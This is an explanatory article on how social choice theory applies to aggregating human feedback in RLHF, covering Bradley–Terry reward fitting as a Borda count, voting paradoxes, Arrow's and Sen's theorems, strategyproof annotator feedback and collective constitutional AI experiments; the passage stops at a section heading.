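# Social choice theory as a guide to aggregating human feedback in AI alignment

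## How human comparisons of AI answers become a collective ranking

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group whose members want different things can arrive at one choice or ranking. Its classic subjects are elections and economic policy. In the past few years researchers have applied it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, because the standard way of training a language model runs into the same problem. Companies train these models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. People sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake and sometimes because they care about different things, but the company still ends up with one model.

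In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued that developers should use methods from social choice theory to settle such disagreements. Training already contains an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one result, even if nobody chose it as such. Constitutional AI, where an AI model judges answers against a list of written rules, has the same problem because someone still has to decide whose rules go on the list.

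### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a language model already trained to predict text, sample two responses to the same prompt, and ask an annotator which is better. In social choice terms, the annotator is a voter and the responses are candidates. Some developers have annotators rank several responses at once and then split each ranking into pairs.

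The developers next fit a reward model, a function r that gives each response a number. To connect numbers with choices they nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal rewards mean an even split. A gap of 1 means that y wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Each recorded comparison, in which an annotator preferred some response y⁺ to another response y⁻, adds a loss of

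−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

and fitting consists of adjusting r until the total loss is as small as possible. This is maximum likelihood estimation: it finds the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice r is a neural network, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

The last step trains the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution in closed form. The new probability of a response y is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r(y)), where r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. When β is large, even a small gap between two rewards shifts a lot of probability toward the response with the higher reward.

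### Disagreement as noise

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that everyone shares the same reward function, r. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer y to z, the formula treats the other 20 preferences as mistakes, as if each person misjudged the shared reward one time in five. That is reasonable enough when annotators are judging which answer gets the arithmetic right. But in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that maximum likelihood belongs to a tradition in which people make noisy estimates of a common truth, whereas people judging an AI's behavior may have legitimate differences of value.

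*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of customers are well off, and that reading about the grant makes each of them one unit worse off and each of the others ten units better off. Mentioning the grant is then better on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2). But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 80–20 split gives leaving it out a reward advantage of 1.39, exactly as it would if every customer mildly preferred leaving it out and a fifth of them had chosen the other answer by mistake.

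Disagreement is not always this harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the individual variation in utility is independent across responses and has the same well-behaved distribution for each, the fit still ranks responses by average utility. The Pell Grant case breaks that condition, since opinions vary far more about one response than about the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has, because a choice between two answers does not show how much people care.

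A further experiment tested for the effect in real reward models, using an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons reflect which response is more helpful and half reflect which is more harmless. The training data did not show the reward model which standard applied to which pair. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a reward model fitted to the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for a model fitted to the helpfulness half and 25.1% for one fitted to both. Almost any way of blending the two halves would produce a rate between the two extremes, so the experiment is better evidence that hidden conflict between standards matters than that any particular rule resolves it.

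### Three rules, three rankings

If the annotators are not all guessing at one truth, someone has to pick a way of combining their rankings, and reasonable ways disagree. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

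The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each other alternative that a voter ranks below it. With three alternatives, a first place gets 2 points and a second place 1. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so the ranking is C, B, A. Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. C is removed first, with 6 first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda ranking.

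Majority votes on each pair of alternatives don't always produce a ranking. Here A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. There is no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. The margins are 1 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 7 for C over A. The ranked pairs rule drops the narrowest win, A over B, and returns the ranking B, C, A. The Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by majority, gives a three-way tie because each alternative beats exactly one other.

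So each of the three alternatives comes first under some respectable rule, and the voters have not changed their minds about anything. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result, with more than two alternatives no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets all of these conditions:

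- Unrestricted domain: the rule handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the output is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, the output ranks it higher.
- Nondictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the output follows whatever everybody else wants.
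- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the output orders two alternatives depends only on how people order those two.

Pairwise majority voting meets the independence condition but can produce cycles, while Borda always produces a ranking but violates independence. Majority voting by an odd number of people never cycles if the answers can be arranged along one line, say from tersest to longest, and each person likes answers less the further they lie from a favorite. There is little reason to expect such preferences for open-ended prompts. Another option is to collect grades or strengths of preference instead of rankings. If only rankings are collected, Conitzer and colleagues say the usual lesson is to weaken independence, since the alternative is to accept dictators, oligarchies or people with vetoes.

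Different ways of weakening Arrow's independence condition lead to different voting rules. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, lets the collective order of two alternatives also depend on how many others each person places between them, and proves that only the Borda count satisfies this weaker condition along with some mild ones. His proof assumes a continuum of voters; Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently and arrive at a different method of deciding which candidate defeats which. Developers can therefore still aggregate annotators' preferences despite Arrow's theorem, but they have to choose among rules that each give up some desirable property.

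### The voting rule inside the reward model

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry reward model have already chosen a voting rule, because under idealized conditions the fitted rewards rank responses exactly by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this older result to RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and the theorem in nearly its present form to Anderson and others in 2009.

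The proof is short. Fix a prompt. Suppose that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and without limit, and that the reward model can give each response any number at all. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The loss is a smooth, convex function of the rewards, so at its minimum the slope with respect to each r(y) is zero. Working out that slope gives, for every response y,

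Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), summing over all other responses z

On the right is y's actual success against the others, which is its Borda score divided by the number of annotators. On the left is the success that the fitted rewards predict. The fit therefore has to get every response's total right, though it may get individual contests wrong. Now add ½ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself. The left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses, y included. This f is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing. Hence a response has a higher reward precisely when it has a higher Borda score. (Sometimes no finite minimum exists, for instance when everyone prefers one response to all the rest. A small penalty on large rewards cures that and leaves the ranking result intact.)

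Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, offer a small case in which this goes against the majority. Five people name their favorite colors. Two rank red first, then green, then blue; three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, with three votes to two against either rival. The Borda scores, however, are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Solving the slope equations numerically, with blue's reward set to 0 because only differences matter, gives red about 0.31 and green about −1.24. The fitted rewards miss every contest:

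| Contest | Share of the five people | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's predicted lead over green is 18 points too low and its predicted result against blue is 18 points too high. These errors cancel, so red's total is correct and it ranks first. If the starting model names each color equally often, training with β = 1 makes it name red 51% of the time and blue 38%. With β = 10, red's share is about 95%. If green is removed from the list, the same five people's preferences give blue a reward lead of 0.41 over red. Removing green, which is nobody's favorite, therefore changes the winner from red to blue, a clear violation of independence.

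Whether red is the wrong answer is debatable. Maskin discusses an election with the same pattern of rankings and defends the Borda count's choice of red. The two people who prefer red to blue rank green in between, which suggests a wide gap, while the three who prefer blue rank red second. On that reading, the minority would lose a lot if blue won, and the majority would lose only a little if red won. The inference requires that an observer have no prior way to tell the alternatives apart. That seems shaky for language models, because their sampled responses are often near-copies of one another, and a paraphrase ranked between two answers is poor evidence of a strong preference.

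The Borda count also doesn't generally reflect how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals its number. From 0.8 up, a hidden coin flip makes the utility either double the number or zero, so the average still equals the number. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average utilities. The alternative at 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but wins only about half of its comparisons, while the alternative at 0.5 wins about 60%. Borda favors broadly acceptable alternatives over those that some people love and others hate, which may be good for a chatbot or may make its answers bland.

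The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6. Borda reportedly answered this complaint by saying that he meant his method for honest people.

The theorem describes an ideal case. Real data cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs, and a real reward model scores all responses through shared parameters, so changing one reward changes others. Under that restriction, the fit may no longer match Borda, and Ge and colleagues show that it may even rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Data preparation can also change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several judgments per pair but keep only the majority's choice, treating disagreement as noise. Each response's Borda score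 on such labels is the number of majority contests it wins, so the fit then follows the Copeland rule. This ranks blue first, red second and green last for the five people and their colors, and gives A, B and C equal rewards for the 23 voters.

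## The proposal to add an explicit voting step to training

Conitzer and colleagues ask developers to choose a voting rule deliberately, since they end up using one anyway. Their paper came out of a workshop on social choice and AI safety in Berkeley, California, in December 2023. Its twelve authors include philosophers and a mathematician who study voting, as well as AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Nathan Lambert. The two fields had had little contact. Lambert, a specialist in reward models, admitted in the Interconnects newsletter post *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* that he had not known whole subfields of economics dealt with the problems he was working on.

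Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, because more people have a say, and more widely accepted. They also expect more accurate feedback on matters of fact, citing research on voting as a way to settle factual questions. But the accuracy argument applies only to disagreements in which somebody is mistaken, and the Bradley–Terry model already handles those reasonably well. The case for a new method therefore rests mostly on disagreements about values. Their position paper tests none of these expectations.

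### Where the vote could go

Reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF) is standard RLHF with an aggregation rule added at one of two points.

The earlier point is before the reward model exists. A jury of m people ranks the same responses, and an aggregation rule F, which economists call a social welfare function, merges their rankings:

R = F(R₁, …, R_m)

The reward model learns from R alone. Fitting it still amounts to a Borda count in the ideal case, but the Borda count of a single ranking is just that ranking, so the result depends on F. For the 23 voters whose preferences gave three different winners under three rules, the choice of F would determine which response the model learns to favor. The drawback is that a jury of ten needs ten times as many rankings per prompt, so developers on a fixed budget can cover only a tenth as many prompts. R also leaves out the margins,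 so it doesn't distinguish a response that won by 12 to 11 from one that won by 23 to 0.

The later point is between the reward model and the training of the language model. Developers record some features f of each annotator, and Lambert suggests that a simple sign-in form would do. They then train a model ψ to predict how a person with given features would rate response y to prompt x. To score a response, they predict the ratings of N people whose features are representative of the population and combine the predictions with a function W:

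r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

The choice of W matters as much here as the choice of F does for a jury. Suppose three simulated people rate one response 9, 9 and 2, and another 6, 6 and 6. The first response wins if W is the average (6.7 to 6), but the second wins if W is the lowest rating (6 to 2). Both choices treat one person's 6 as equivalent to another's, which isn't necessary when combining rankings.

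This design lets developers correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators, since the simulated sample can match the population even if the annotators did not. But Conitzer and colleagues expect ψ to work only for people, prompts and responses like those it was trained on. Its predictions will probably be worst for groups with few annotators, which are the groups the correction is supposed to help. People with the same recorded features also disagree, and a model that predicts the same rating for all of them hides that disagreement.

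A more radical proposal replaces reinforcement learning with simulated collective decisions. For each prompt, ψ predicts everyone's ratings of the candidate responses, a voting rule picks a winner, and the language model learns to imitate the winning responses. The rule could also pick several winners and merge them into one reply that lists typical answers. Alternatively, developers could skip this training and hold the simulated vote each time somebody uses the system. With 20 candidate responses and 200 simulated voters, ψ would have to predict 4,000 ratings before the user sees a reply. The candidates would also come from a model with no fine-tuning, and if they are all bad, the winner will be bad too. Adding simulated voters doesn't correct errors in ψ, because ψ predicts every voter's ratings and can be wrong in the same direction for all of them.

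### Whom to ask, and about what

Developers first have to decide whose preferences to count. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals, who would need somebody to speak for them. Since asking everyone is usually impossible, developers could draw a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Past projects mostly hired annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but large representative samples are feasible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 15,000 people with representative samples from five countries. Developers also have to decide whether all votes should count equally. They could give more weight to experienced annotators, or less to people who influence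 one another, but either would violate the democratic norm that it shouldn't matter who cast which ballot.

The next decision is what people should vote on. Voting on whole neural networks is impractical, so most projects use a few sampled responses to a prompt. The options could also be probability distributions over responses, which would let a system vary its answers. That might be fairer on a controversial question, where any single answer will leave out something that matters to one side.

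Conitzer and colleagues want a feedback format that people find natural, that is informative about their values, and that developers can use in training. Written comments meet the first two requirements but are hard to train on. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically would be easy for them and for developers, but the results would contain no information about people's values. One suggestion is to let people choose among comparisons, ratings, approval votes and free text, and have a language model convert everything into ratings. However, any errors the model made in the conversion would look like people's preferences.

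In Constitutional AI, each written principle could act as a voter that ranks the responses. Conitzer and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which annotators rank responses and justify their rankings with principles from a fixed menu. The system learns to rate responses on each principle separately, then learns how to combine the ratings. This would make it easier to see why a response won. People would still have to agree on the menu, perhaps by an earlier vote, and the step that combines the ratings would have to resolve conflicts between principles such as honesty and kindness.

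### Annotators who vote strategically

Averaging people's ratings can reward misreporting, as the Borda count does. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 3 would make the average 5, but reporting 0 would make it 4, which is closer to the rating she believes is right. If developers use the median instead, reporting 0 makes no difference, because the middle value of 0, 6 and 6 is still 6. Under the median, no one can bring the collective rating closer to the one they believe is right by misreporting.

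But annotators may care more about which response the model gives than about the rating. Suppose an annotator honestly rates response X at 6 and response Y at 5. The other two annotators give X a 2 and a 9, and give Y a 7 and a 9. The medians are 6 for X and 7 for Y, so Y wins. If she rates X at 10 instead, its median rises to 9 and X wins.

A simple majority vote would remove that incentive when there are only two responses, but no reasonable rule does when there are three or more. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three alternatives to win, either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets somebody gain by misreporting.

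Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend this result to RLHF. In their model, each of k annotators values a response by a weighted sum of its features, and a strategic annotator answers as if she had different weights. They prove that two existing methods for diverse feedback can be manipulated. Under one, a single annotator can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her interest in a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that any fully strategyproof method, meaning one under which no annotator can gain by answering dishonestly, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or 1% with 100 annotators.

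Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small remaining incentive to misreport. It works like this:

1. For each annotator, estimate the feature weights by maximum likelihood and put a margin of error around them.
2. Take the median across annotators, feature by feature, for every combination of weights within the margins.
3. Choose the behavior whose welfare is highest when judged by the least favorable of these medians.

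The method gets around the 1/k limit by assuming that the AI system can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The decision then splits into separate choices between more and less of each feature, and the median works like a majority vote on each one. Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating, just as in a vote between two candidates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, if each annotator's comparisons cover the possible behaviors well, the remaining incentive to misreport shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Part of the welfare loss shrinks only as the number of annotators grows. The independence assumption is hard to accept for text, where a more detailed answer is usually a longer one. Like a majority vote, the median also ignores how strongly people feel.

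In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences and look for exactly strategyproof rules. One rule holds a separate vote on each pair of responses the deployed model will have to choose between. Another, random dictatorship, draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody has a reason to misreport, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't exclude random dictatorship, since it applies only to rules that don't use chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce the rule's expected effects on everyone, so developers would not need to train one model per person. Both rules give a majority with a slight preference as much weight as one with a strong preference.

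How much strategic feedback matters in practice is unclear. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider it a less pressing concern than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and training produces scores instead of one winner. They suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems. That seems right for a paid annotator who sees a few dozen pairs, but less likely to hold for a public consultation on a company's rules, where an organized group can know exactly which rule it wants to change.

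### Objections to counting preferences

Dai and Fleisig also question how far the comparison with elections goes. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and every voter can rank all of them. In RLHF, each annotator sees a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has seen. Axioms therefore have to cover unseen cases. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity, for instance, to require that if everyone in the population would prefer one response to another by more than some margin, its score must be higher by more than that margin, even if neither response appeared in training. RLCHF doesn't guarantee this, because even if F respects unanimity on every prompt that a jury ranked, the reward model may violate it on a new prompt. However, Dai and Fleisig see generalizing from feedback and aggregating it as separate problems, and they think that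 RLHF researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first. There is still a case for choosing F carefully, though it guarantees less than it would in an election.

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers may measure how much users would enjoy the model, but not whether building it would be right. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, training on their majority vote about which responses are harmful will produce a harmful model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat feedback as information about what matters and align AI systems with norms that the affected parties negotiate for each use, such as the norms of a good assistant.

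Part of this objection is compatible with social choice theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest remedies that include a veto for copyright holders and extra weight for the people a harm would affect most, and both are unequal aggregation rules. Negotiators who fail to agree on a norm will also need some procedure for deciding. The objection applies more strongly to the questions developers ask. If they ask about enjoyment, no choice of F will turn the answers into moral judgments.

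In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) object to two other popular targets: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance when an AI system affects several parties, and that both have the wrong kind of justification. They propose instead that AI systems follow principles that come out of a fair process and that people with different values could accept. A vote might be part of such a process, but winning it would not be enough to make a principle fair, since a majority can vote to ignore a minority's legitimate claims.

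Countries or communities could also have their own AI systems, which would reduce the need for aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group that can't agree on a restaurant and may do better to split up. But separate systems could divide people unnecessarily, and might come into conflict if their goals differ. A government that wants one system for all its citizens would still have to aggregate their preferences.

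### What AI companies have tried

The clearest use of an explicit aggregation rule in training is an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained, and the participants cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus", the product over groups g of the estimated chance that a member agrees:

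GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

Multiplying the groups' levels of support protects small groups. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the participants, a statement with 95% support in the larger group and 30% in the smaller has 82% support overall but scores only 0.29. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. Huang and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.723 to keep 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

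Researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and math, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard benchmark. The comparison is weak evidence about the voting rule, because the two lists of principles shared only about half their ideas. Participants also mostly agreed with one another, so a plain count of approvals might have produced a similar list. The researchers merged and reworded the winning statements, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

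OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that collected rankings much like those an RLCHF jury would provide. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts on contested subjects. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. No voting rule determined which changes OpenAI adopted; an internal review decided, weighing them against safety policy and product plans.

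A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), did use explicit formulas, but to measure models instead of training them. Participants rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Each criterion that a response meets adds to its score the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average therefore adds 10 points, as does one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10. To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues also ranked the responses by their average position across participants, which is equivalent to the Borda count. The scores and the ranking agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs of responses. Hitzig and colleagues note that other ways of aggregating would give different scores.

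Other recent exercises were consultations. Anthropic asked people from different fields and traditions to comment on the values in Claude's constitution, surveyed Americans about AI, and interviewed 81,000 Claude users. None of these published exercises used a voting rule to combine annotators' feedback before it reached the reward model of a released system. In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues still described standard RLHF as largely sidestepping the question of how to reconcile people's preferences, and considered it unclear what should replace it.

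## Impossibility results and the axioms that reward learning fails

The theorems cited as proof that RLHF can't aggregate preferences properly prove different things. Arrow's theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen show that no aggregation rule can meet certain sets of conditions. Results about Condorcet cycles show that some majority preferences can't be represented by giving each response a single score. The results that pose the biggest problem for current practice show that the fitting method can miss a good ranking even when the reward model is able to express it.

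### Arrow and Sen applied to RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats annotators as voters and concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all annotators equally. Mishra advises developers to publish their voting rule in the model's documentation and to build models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody.

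The conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. Rules that weaken Arrow's independence condition can treat annotators equally, and Maskin's version of the condition singles out the Borda count. Under these rules, however, the order of two responses may depend on which other responses were sampled.

This dependence may matter more in RLHF than in elections, because a language model often produces near-copies of the same answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists sensitivity to such clones among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. For example, if 60 of 100 annotators prefer response y to response z, y wins the Borda count. If a slightly worse paraphrase of z is then added, and everyone ranks it just below z, z gets 140 points and y gets 120. z now wins, although no annotator has changed their preference between y and z.

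Mishra's case for publishing the aggregation rule holds even without an impossibility theorem. Two companies with identical annotators can end up with different models because they combined the answers differently, and outsiders can't check this without knowing the rules.

Sen's theorem doesn't use independence, so weakening that condition doesn't avoid the result. Under the theorem, no procedure can do all of the following: handle every combination of preferences, never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. The last condition is meant for private matters, such as the color of one's own walls. Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd acquaintance and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the acquaintance read it. The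 acquaintance would most like the prude to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. The prude's right rules out making him read it, and the acquaintance's right rules out nobody reading it. That leaves the acquaintance reading it, but both of them would rather the prude did.

Mishra's illustration, with three statements about a political party, doesn't produce this conflict, because one of the statements respects both rights and the annotators don't unanimously prefer anything to it. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Mishra's inference that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen shows only that some combinations of preferences produce the conflict. In his example, it arises because two people each care about what the other reads. A developer could let users adjust their own assistants and disregard their preferences about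 other people's chats. This would sometimes override a unanimous preference, but only when the unanimity depends on those preferences about other people's chats.

### What a single score cannot represent

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a reward function can capture majority preferences exactly when those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A reward function r captures majority preferences if r(y) > r(z) whenever a majority prefers y to z.

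A cycle like the one among the 23 voters would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking will match them. This argument doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, so a different formula for the reward model wouldn't avoid the problem.

How often cycles occur is harder to say. Liu and colleagues assume a Luce model, in which each annotator builds a ranking at random from the top down. Every response has a positive weight, and the chance of being picked next is proportional to that weight among the responses still left. If there are at least three annotators and all weights lie between two fixed positive limits, then for n responses

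P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of annotators and on the limits. One way to see why is to divide the responses into separate triples. With three annotators and equal weights, any given triple forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the other triples. Thirty responses contain ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7%. With only four, it is at most 22%.

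These figures describe small panels judging many responses. Under the same Luce model, a very large panel would nearly always rank a fixed set of responses by their weights, without any cycle. The cycles in the theorem therefore come largely from who happened to be on the panel, and they don't show that the population's values are cyclical. The limits on the weights also matter, because they keep even the worst response from falling too far behind the best as more responses are added. One cycle among hundreds of responses may do little harm, especially if it involves poor answers that training will make rare anyway.

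Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often annotators' judgments of AI responses form cycles, which would be more informative than the theorem. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produced a cycle. The simulation treats every division as equally likely, which may not be true of real populations. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2001 study that found cyclical preferences in real data, but one example is little evidence of how often they occur.

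Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) come closer in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They used people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, and represented the items in increasing detail. In a coarse representation, items with the same description get the same reward, which hides some disagreements. More detail preserved more information about the items but made the pooled preferences harder to fit with any single set of rewards. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, preferences can be hard to fit without being cyclical. For example, the five people with favorite colors had a clear majority ranking, but the Bradley–Terry rewards still missed every contest.

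Liu and colleagues take their result as a reason to use methods without a reward model, such as Nash learning from human feedback. That seems premature without a measured rate of preference cycles. Reward models have a better-established problem that arises even without cycles.

### Linear social choice

In *linear social choice*, the setting that Ge and colleagues introduced, each response y is a list of numbers x_y, its features. A reward model is a list of weights θ, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features:

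r(y) = θ · x_y

This resembles a neural network in which only the last layer is trained. Each annotator is assumed to rank responses by their own weights, and the aggregation rule has to return a ranking that some set of weights can produce. This restriction can be severe. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses with a single feature, at 0, 1 and 2. If the feature were length, a linear reward could favor longer or shorter responses, but it could never put the medium one first.

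Ge and colleagues test rules against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the output ranks it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weights can produce it, the rule outputs that ranking.

Each axiom can always be satisfied. Every annotator's ranking satisfies Pareto optimality, and by assumption some weights produce that ranking. The second axiom applies only if a suitable ranking exists.

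With unrestricted rewards and complete data, the standard fit is a Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency. The linear fit can fail both. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four responses are enough to show this. Suppose that two thirds of annotators rank the responses a, b, d, c, and one third rank them d, c, b, a. Weights of (1, 3) produce the first ranking and weights of (−1, 0) produce the second. Everybody prefers d to c. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss numerically gives weights of about (0.318, 0.224):

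| Response | Features | Fitted reward | Borda points per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.860 | 2.00 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.542 | 1.67 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.67 |
| d | (−0.02, 0.01) | −0.004 | 1.67 |

The fit ranks d last, below c, which violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a two-thirds majority supports the ranking a, b, d, c on every pair where annotators disagree, and weights of (1, 3) would produce that ranking. Under an unrestricted fit, d would tie with b for second place.

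This happens because the same weights must fit all six comparisons. The model ranks d above c only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The other five comparisons involve a or b, which are much further from the other responses (a is 100 times as far from c as d is). Changing the weights therefore affects the fit to those five comparisons a lot and the fit to the comparison between c and d hardly at all. Among weights that rank d at least as high as c, the best are about (0.205, 0.41), and they raise the total loss per annotator from 3.905 to 3.908. Ranking c and d the wrong way round adds only 0.002 to the loss, while the better fit to the other comparisons reduces it by 0.005.

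Making the weights larger doesn't help. Weights of (10, 30) would give d a lead of 0.1 over c, but they would also put a 50 points above c, adding a loss of about 50 for each annotator who prefers c to a. Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a budget, in which disagreement limits how large the weights can be, and long or common comparisons have the most influence on how the fit sets them. They also construct a case in which fixing the total size of the weights in advance reverses a single annotator's preference.

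The reversal in the example is tiny. A gap of 0.004 would leave a trained model about equally likely to give either response, so the practical harm is that a preference everyone shares has no useful effect on training.

### The general theorem, and how often it matters

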